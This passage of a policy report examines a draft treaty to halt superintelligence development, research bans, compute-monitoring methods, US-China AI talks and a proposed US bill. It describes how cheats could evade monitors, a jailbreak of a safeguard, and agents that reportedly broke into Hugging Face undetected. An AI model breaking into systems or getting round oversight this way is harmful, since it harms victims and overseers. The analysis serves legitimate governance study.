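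Smaller countries could too easily qualify as threats under the draft. On its own assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, which would cost well under a million dollars at 2025 rents. Under Article II, a country outside the treaty that trained such a model would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Article XII requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and a reasonable government would not bomb anyone over a model weaker than one already on the internet, but the text leaves that judgement to the government considering the attack.

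Scher and colleagues reply that states already do such things. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet virus, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that written rules would at least make the threat clear and add limits. That is a fair point about treaty members, but outsiders would not have consented to the rules. The draft's appeal to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter is weak, since that article covers countries that have suffered an armed attack.

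### Why the draft also bans research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". Their draft treaty includes them because they think the cap on training would otherwise gradually become less effective.

Scher and colleagues use the lower estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, a threefold gain each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The limit on clusters would weaken even sooner, because after about two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 can do at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering both limits until they were inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

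Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have time to adjust the limits if the computation needed fell steadily, but a jump might come without warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI that hardly depends on large computers, which would make counting chips useless.

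Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or greatly reduce the computation it needs
- ways to train a model across scattered computers, or to evade the treaty's limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the agency sorts this work into "controlled" research, which it monitors, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may do. Members must not assist prohibited research in any way, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities.

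The text of Article VIII covers only "significant" improvements, but its notes call for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train. The notes also mention extending the ban to brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and the rule-based programs of early AI research, if any of these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

Each country would set its own penalties. Scher and colleagues say these may need to be severe, and in a footnote they suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 asked for much less and left colleagues free to teach and publish what they knew.

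### Checking what researchers do

Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because an idea for a better training method can exist only in someone's head. Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, took up this problem the following summer in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He lists 28 possible measures, though he notes that five are not verification in the usual sense.

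Companies and laboratories with the skill to do forbidden research would have to declare themselves. An AI system would read their code, experiment logs and research documents and report anything suspicious, ideally without showing trade secrets to a human inspector. Auditors would work full time inside the most important organisations, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear plants since 1978. Researchers would register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing them. Their work computers would run monitoring software. If that wasn't enough, they might have to work in secure rooms without their phones.

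Scher would rely mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret projects. He suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, and asylum for informants' families. Inspectors would question scientists who used to do restricted work, scientists in neighbouring fields, and officials likely to know of a hidden programme. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would conduct such interviews, and the scientist's own government could sit in. The agency could also track where these scientists work. Scher adds search warrants from an international judge, undercover operations and lie detectors, though he concedes that lie detectors have not been shown to be reliable for screening.

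He makes a particularly clever proposal that inspectors read the code of every large training run and look for methods that nobody had published before the treaty. A secret team might invent a better training method on a few hidden chips, but to get a powerful model out of it they would probably need a large data center, which inspectors would be watching. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

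Scher acknowledges that most of these measures could miss research on small clusters. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. A hidden laboratory could therefore make progress, though at a disadvantage, because large experiments are easier to detect and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at large scale.

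Scher is more hopeful that the threat of prison would deter people from doing the research. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would mean that one year's algorithmic improvement took ten years. That would keep the training cap effective for far longer, but Scher calls the figure speculative, and it assumes that people, rather than AI systems, do the research.

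In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI by themselves, so the treaty could safely let companies run them. That assumption is weakening. By May 2026 Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's code, and Scher now expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A ban on research would then have to govern what people ask their AI systems to do. He proposes automated screening of all inputs and outputs of models capable of such research. Companies already screen for attempts to build weapons, so the method is familiar. But few users would expect a treaty on superintelligence to let foreign inspectors monitor their chatbot conversations, even if only a program read them.

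He also suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a new model's training data, so that the model would be poor at AI research. The limit would presumably make it poor at most other programming too.

### The burden on universities and open publication

A ban on a research subject applies even to small laboratories, which compute thresholds usually spare. A doctoral student who finds a much better training algorithm using a single chip might have broken the law. The treaty also restricts training across scattered computers, which some hospitals use to build a shared model without pooling their patients' records. That use might well be approved as harmless, but the hospitals would have to ask permission. Engineers working to reduce the electricity AI chips use would have to stop altogether, because Scher and colleagues fear that efficient chips would be easier to hide.

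Estimates of how many people this affects depend on who is counted. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, some 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, and about a million employees of the relevant hardware companies. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure for the researchers who matter. Many of them publish their papers and code freely, and he accepts that this would have to change in high-risk fields.

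The case for the ban rests on the alternative. Anyone who wants a cap on training to last for decades must do something about better algorithms, and it is less intrusive to supervise tens of thousands of specialists than to inspect everybody's computer. Governments have also done something similar before. American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them since 1946, and physics flourished all the same. (How free speech law limits such rules is a matter for the section on encryption.)

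But this argument depends on the length of the halt. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after two years a training run at the cap could achieve as much as a run nine times larger does today. That would seriously weaken the cap, but governments could compensate by lowering it to about a ninth of its original level. They could therefore enforce a two-year halt without restricting what anyone studies, unless there were a breakthrough or progress ran at the fast end of the estimates. A research ban becomes hard to avoid only if five years might be too short, as Scher and colleagues believe.

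The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. AI training methods have thousands of uses and much of the knowledge is already public, whereas a bomb design has one use and is useless without uranium or plutonium.

Worse, nobody has worked out where the line between banned and permitted research would run. The draft treaty leaves this to the agency, and Scher's study of verification deliberately sets it aside, though he concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what a piece of research will lead to. Researchers at Google, for example, introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, the sort of specific application that the treaty encourages. To catch it, officials would have had to police research on translation. They could just as easily ban too much. Training models on human preferences began partly as safety research, and it later turned raw language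 models into the chatbots that made AI a mass product. A cautious official would have stopped it, along with much of the safety research for which the treaty is supposed to buy time.

Officials would have reason to be cautious, because approving the wrong paper might help to end the world and they would lose nothing by blocking a harmless one. The draft lets researchers ask the agency to clarify or change what is restricted, but it gives them no independent body to appeal to, so they would have only whatever recourse their national courts allowed. Scher himself warns that governments could use his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning governments might apply them badly.

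Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold more power than any government in history. That is a good reason to want a public check on AI companies, but a poor reason to give two governments, one of them a dictatorship, power over what the rest of the world may research. A narrower ban could list forbidden methods, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals for inspection. Scientists could obey such a ban and challenge it in court. But it would miss any method nobody had thought to list, which is what worries Scher and colleagues most.

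### How such treaties end

The draft treaty has no end date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, though these don't appear in the treaty's articles. Researchers would need a years-long record of success in making AI safe, and experts would have to agree that the methods work. Controls on misuse would also have to be strong, and a single, globally monitored project would have to be ready to build the technology cautiously.

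The omission is normal. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed eight earlier regimes, covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified the conditions under which the treaty would end because it was no longer needed. Instead, they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Several countries have withdrawn from arms control treaties. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits on battleships lapsed two years later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty banned. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that it had the right to. No country has withdrawn from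 the Biological Weapons Convention, though members have accused one another of violating it and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had.

Finke compares possible tests for relaxing a cap on AI training and finds that the more accurate ones tend to be harder to apply. Everyone can see when a fixed date arrives, but the date doesn't show whether AI is safe, and companies can spend the last months preparing to race. If the test were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the treaty could stage an accident. Progress in safety research would be the best guide, but it is hard to measure. In Finke's example, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a safeguard against harmful answers, and none of them got past it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

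Finke recommends that governments cap AI for five years and use that time to set up an organisation to write the conditions for relaxing the cap. This staged approach draws on the ozone treaties, in which governments agreed on research and cooperation in 1985 and on binding cuts two years later. Because AI moves faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for ending them until later. If members could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center, so members could react before an outsider overtook them.

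A country that withdraws from the draft treaty must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It also remains a possible target of Protective Actions. These conditions leave a right to withdraw in name only for countries with a modern chip industry, such as Japan or South Korea.

The two plans also fail in opposite ways. Under Finke's plan, a government could make the cap lapse by refusing every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the restrictions continue until the Council agrees to lift them, so either the United States or China could keep the whole world under the cap indefinitely, regardless of the evidence. Finke's plan is more likely to attract signatures and is clearly better for anyone worried about overreach. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably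 kill everyone has good reason to prefer Scher and colleagues' plan.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have signed nothing that limits AI development. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* identifies this mismatch as a problem that any new talks should avoid. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when it was written. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

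More than two years passed without another official dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed to start one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) welcomed the decision as significant and overdue. But in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would at most try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

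On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Trump was still resisting calls to slow AI down, arguing that this would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

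Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later with an agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' descriptions side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the American wording doesn't show that the two powers had taken up the subject of the open letter and the draft treaty.

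A malfunctioning AI agent that breaks into foreign computers can look just like an attack by the government of the country it came from, and a quick call through the channel could prevent retaliation. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in control of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the next round of talks was still due, and neither government had said publicly how serious an incident must be to require a warning, who would staff the line, or what would happen after a call (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

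Scher and colleagues included a hotline among the measures that governments could take immediately. In their sketch, the two countries would then tell each other in advance about large training runs and exchange confidential lists of data centers before any limits on training took effect. Neither government has publicly offered to take those steps.

The hotline also depends on what the companies know and pass on. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the US government would have had nothing to report for the first six days after the break-in ended, because OpenAI had not yet noticed it.

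## Monitoring computing power to detect forbidden training

A government that agrees to limit AI training will want evidence that its rival is doing the same. Nobody can directly observe that a training run is not happening, so a monitor has to find every chip capable of serious AI work and establish what each one did. If the unexplained chip time adds up to less than a forbidden run needs, no such run took place.

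*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks: that operators truthfully describe what they ran on their declared chips, that what they ran was allowed, that they ran nothing else on those chips, and that nobody owns a large undeclared cluster. A cheat will target the weakest check, so strengthening only the other three does little good.

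Most of the team works at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. They describe six largely independent "layers" of methods: security features inside chips, taps on the networks that connect them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. They designed these for operations that use thousands of chips for months, and they see it as an advantage that the methods would leave smaller users alone.

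### How many chips a forbidden run takes

An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts (MW), the same as 5,500 American homes. Together these figures show how large a secret operation would have to be.

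| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's cap) | 290 | 0.35 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 2,900 | 3.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (the former US threshold) | 29,000 | 35 MW |

Sixteen chips, the most that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. (The treaty's own figures assume chips about two and a half times as fast, which would shorten this to two years.)

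The same arithmetic shows how accurately a monitor must account for chip use. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s, which provide ten million chip-days over 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 2.9% of the total, and a run of 10²⁴ takes 0.29%. A monitor who could explain 98% of the chips' time could rule out the larger run but not the smaller one. If the threshold is cut tenfold, the share of time left unexplained must also shrink tenfold.

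### Finding the chips

It makes sense to start counting AI chips at the factory, because so few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip's identity and follow it through packaging, shipping and installation. Buyers would register their chips with a central authority and update the entry whenever they sold one. Inspectors would visit the declared data centers, compare a random sample of chips with the register, and install cameras at the exits to detect any chips being removed. New chips could also transmit their approximate location, which would help most against smuggling.

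The chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but the facilities it has located hold only 15% of the total. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to small companies that Epoch can name, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. If 1% of the world's chips stayed hidden, and each was as fast as an H100, they could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers would find many more chips, but they would still have to find nearly all the chips.

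Satellites can help find the largest sites, mainly because data centers need distinctive cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, which is roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A secret run at the EU's threshold would need only about a third of that power. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need more than 30 MW, but its operator could divide it among six sites of 5,000 chips each. Training across distant sites is less efficient, though Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government would accept the loss of efficiency. They also point out that about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, and that most data center power is used for work other than AI. They would therefore track chips and use the search for buildings as a supplement.

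Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of any monitoring regime to fail as thresholds drop. Inspectors can watch declared chips whatever the threshold is, and can have the whole building's power cut if they are still unsure, but they can do neither with chips they don't know about. If chip production is under control, however, no new chips can be added to the hidden stock, so the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins.

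### Checking what the chips did

Operators would keep a log of every job, including the code, the data, the chips used and the hours. A monitor would test the log by repeating short, randomly chosen stretches of work on other computers. For a training run, this means starting from a saved intermediate version of the model, running the declared code on the declared data, and checking whether the result matches the next saved version.

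A monitor can detect false records by checking a small random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks hit at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, no matter how much traffic the data center handles. This assumes that each check gives a clear answer. Rerunning a job seldom gives exactly the same numbers, so the monitor must allow some difference, and a dishonest operator may be able to hide work inside that allowance or design data that makes a false record pass.

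Re-running a job also requires the company's code and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing it in a shared facility where the monitor supplies and secures the computers, while the company's side controls everything that leaves the building. Ideally, the only information to leave would be a "pass" or "fail". Both sides would have to trust the hardware, though, and a rival government may well suspect that someone has tampered with the chips during manufacture.

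A log can describe every listed job correctly and leave others out. Power meters can reveal the omitted jobs, because chips that draw more electricity than the declared jobs need must be doing something else. The meters reveal little about content, since a model answering questions about sport draws about the same power as one answering questions about hacking. Training is also easy to disguise. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses about 40% of a chip's capacity and inference about 20%, so a cheat could make training look like inference by running it at half speed. The run would take twice as long, which a government might gladly accept. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read the code once, while sensors record the chips' pattern of activity, and return only if the pattern changes. Baker and colleagues think such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small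 share of undeclared work. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could not tolerate this, since a violation might use 0.29% of a large company's chip time.

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables that connect a data center with the outside world. Their device would compute hashes of all the traffic, which are short fingerprints that don't reveal the original data. The monitor would receive only the fingerprints, while the operator kept the data. If the monitor later questioned a fingerprint, the operator would have to send the corresponding data to a secure facility, and any alteration would show because the data would no longer match the fingerprint. The device would also rewrite unused fields in the traffic and even out its timing, since someone could hide messages in either. An optical splitter would let the operator confirm that only fingerprints reach the monitor.

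These taps would make it hard to get a finished model out of the building, but they would not stop a secret training run, so they offer weaker protection against a company or government that wants to use the model inside. Taps between individual chips could expose the training itself, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips.

A simpler option is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas chips that answer users mostly send and receive text. Using published figures for Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart calculate that a group of 128 H100s exchanges about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction during training but needs only about 85 kilobytes a second for text inference, roughly 1.5 million times less. Even if methods of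 training over slow connections improved 10,000-fold, they find, a limit of 125 kilobytes a second would make training across groups about 100 times slower while still allowing text inference.

Inspectors could enforce this by checking cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. The limit would probably rule out generating images and video. Loading the Llama model through such a connection would take 75 days, so operators would also need short periods at full speed. A single group of 128 chips could still train a model by itself and, by the arithmetic above, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months and 10²⁵ in about six years. The method could therefore enforce a limit near the EU's threshold, but the draft treaty's cap would require much smaller groups, which may be too small to run the best models efficiently.

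### Chips that report on themselves

AI chips could produce some of this evidence. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a record of the code and data behind each result. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties feed encrypted information into a program they have both approved and receive only the agreed output. Nvidia and other companies already offer versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to evaluate a model confidentially.

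In principle these features give the most complete view of what a chip has done, but the evidence comes from hardware held by the suspected cheat, whose own companies may have designed it. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart think it would be faster to seal each existing chip in a tamper-proof box with a small, secure second processor.

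Some proposals go further and have the chip enforce the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes built-in caps on computation and "offline licensing", under which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working. Unlike every other method, this also works on chips nobody can find. But it gives whoever issues the licences the power to disable another country's computers, including those that have nothing to do with forbidden training. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A more cautious arrangement would let the owner issue its own licences from a few known chips while the monitor watches, so that the monitor learns which chips are running but cannot turn them off. Any government worried about overreach should insist on something like this.

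### What employees know

Building a frontier model takes many people, and some of them may report forbidden training. The models' papers list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centers. Besides rewards like those Scher suggests, Baker and colleagues propose anonymous reports and regular in-person meetings between employees and the monitor, which would make it harder for an employer to silence anyone. To protect trade secrets, the monitor could ask only questions that both sides had agreed on. Scher and colleagues also propose sting operations against people who buy or sell unregistered chips, though they expect these to catch private groups rather than governments.

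Employees can expose violations that technical methods miss, including attempts to defeat those methods. Nobody knows how reliable employees would be as a safeguard. A government could limit a secret project to a small group of people it had vetted and kept under surveillance, and as AI systems write more of the code, fewer people will need to know about the project.

The table compares the methods. The times are estimates by Scher and Thiergart, except the one for taps on outside cables, which comes from Cankaya and colleagues.

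| Method | What the monitor learns | What stays private | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory tracking and chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is | What it computes | Under a year | Staff, and disclosure of sales |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay put | Code, data and models | Under a year; jointly monitored exits, under two | Inspectors and site security |
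| Satellites | Location of large sites | Everything inside | Available now | Little extra for governments that have them |
| Re-running samples | Whether the log is true | Code and data, if the shared facility is secure | Years of work on a trusted facility | A separate data center |
| Power meters and similar sensors | How hard the chips worked | Content | Under two years | Up to one sensor per chip |
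| Taps on outside cables | Fingerprints of all traffic | Content, unless software in the secure facility checks it | A design; a small team could build a demonstration in months | Storage of all the traffic |
| Bandwidth limits | Whether groups of chips can train together | Code and content | Under two years | Loss of images and video |
| Security features in chips | Potentially every job | Depends on the design | Two to five years for new chips | Up to $120 billion for 4 million chips |
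| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Anything outside the agreed questions | Available now | Low |

The methods that are ready now mostly establish where chips are. Methods for establishing what the chips are doing need more development, which had received little funding when Baker and colleagues wrote. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one leading family of monitoring hardware, and $2 million to $10 million that a funder announced in 2025 for similar work.

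### How long monitoring can deter cheating

A monitor may discover a secret run too late for anyone to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that agree to pause frontier development for 36 months. Each can keep its word or secretly resume work. Both continue to acquire chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.

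Gan gives each outcome a value that combines survival, strategic control and cost. If both countries keep the agreement, each gets 2.5. If one breaks it while the other keeps it, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If they race openly, each gets 1.0. Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up in the race.

The countries can pay for monitoring of intensity *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme if there were one. The response window, *w*, is the number of months the cheat needs to catch up. The chance that nobody discovers the programme in time is then e^(−*mw*). If inspectors do discover it, the other country resumes work and both are in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

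2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*)

This simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. But no country will spend more on monitoring than the 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 it gains by cooperating. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

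At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader, twice its six-month lag, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. With more chips, it would need only 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two years, even though the capability gap has not changed. This catch-up time falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's value to either country.

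| Change to the baseline | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and each can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Resuming work takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | It never holds |

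Gan assumes that shared safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating to about 2.6 and reduces the window needed to 5.4 months. Cheaper monitoring lets the countries buy more of it, and the agreement then lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up.

Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The results are sensitive to those values. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses, puts the risk of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 75%. When the countries in the model take risks of around that size into account, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that neither country would resume it after catching the other cheating, so the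 threat to resume does not deter cheating.

The model also assumes that governments weigh costs against benefits, so its minimum level of monitoring is enough even though inspectors discover only 32% of secret programmes in time. Few people who fear extinction would accept a 68% chance that a cheat succeeds. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks away at the start overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes work when the pause ends and still reaches the final milestone first.

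So the dates are poor guides for negotiators, but the mechanism behind them is plausible. A pause that lets countries keep collecting chips makes cheating easier every month. In the model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so freezing the stock of chips would stop it from shrinking. This is another reason to begin monitoring at the factory, especially for a long pause. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035.

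### Reporting rules already in law

The EU's threshold relies on companies to report on themselves, as the American one did. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must then meet extra requirements for testing, security and reporting serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can update the threshold without a new law, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, so it can respond when better algorithms make the number obsolete.

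The American rule came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the federal government about the work, their protections for the weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP a second, about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed, had to report its location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

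The order's two reporting thresholds left a gap. A company could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days on 29,000 H100s, a cluster well below the size it had to report. The company still had to report the model, but if it didn't, an official looking for unreported models would not have found the cluster on any list.

Self-reporting is a reasonable basis for domestic law because employees can expose a false report, investors ask questions, regulators can examine products, and false reports can bring penalties. None of this constrains a rival government that has decided to cheat. A threshold in domestic law can therefore limit companies long before anyone can enforce the same threshold in a treaty.

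### What monitoring reveals about cloud customers

Cloud companies rent out many of their chips, so records of what the chips did also contain information about customers. The least intrusive form of monitoring resembles the checks banks make on new clients. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require such checks on people and organisations that buy computing power. The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule in January 2024, under which American cloud companies would verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. Such records show who rented the chips and how many they used, but not what a customer's data contains.

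Checking the work itself is much more intrusive, because re-running a sample of a customer's training job requires giving the monitor's computers that customer's code and data. The declarations that Baker and colleagues describe would also include usage data (what people asked a model and what it answered). They want operators to supply this only through technology that keeps it confidential. In their view, fixed tests are the most private way to examine it but may miss unfamiliar tricks. Human inspectors can follow up a suspicion, but they also remember what they read. AI inspectors could also follow up suspicions and have their memories erased afterwards, if they become reliable enough.

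The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose would hide customers' messages from the monitor but not from the cloud company. The cloud company would have to store all the fingerprinted traffic for as long as the agreement required, either in readable form or with the keys to decrypt it. A company that now promises to delete a hospital's or law firm's queries immediately could no longer do so. The stored messages would be a new target for hackers and for any government that wanted them for reasons unrelated to AI training.

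Power meters and bandwidth limits need no such archive, but they are less precise, and a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to enforce with them. A government that wants to protect cloud customers therefore has good reason to set the cap high enough for these methods to work.

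## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A national legislature can halt AI development at home without waiting for a treaty or for inspectors to enforce one. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write rules for any development allowed afterward.

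### What the bill forbids

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is a system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

Three weeks earlier, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had described a looser test in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the coming bill. That test included systems that merely match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary also listed "undermining the U.S. government" as a way to disempower humanity. Taken alone, that phrase could describe a program that writes effective attacks on officials. A court would probably require something much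 worse, because the sentence is about humanity losing power, but a law against human extinction doesn't need the phrase.

The bill would separately ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first, the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and it would count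 use inside a company as deployment.

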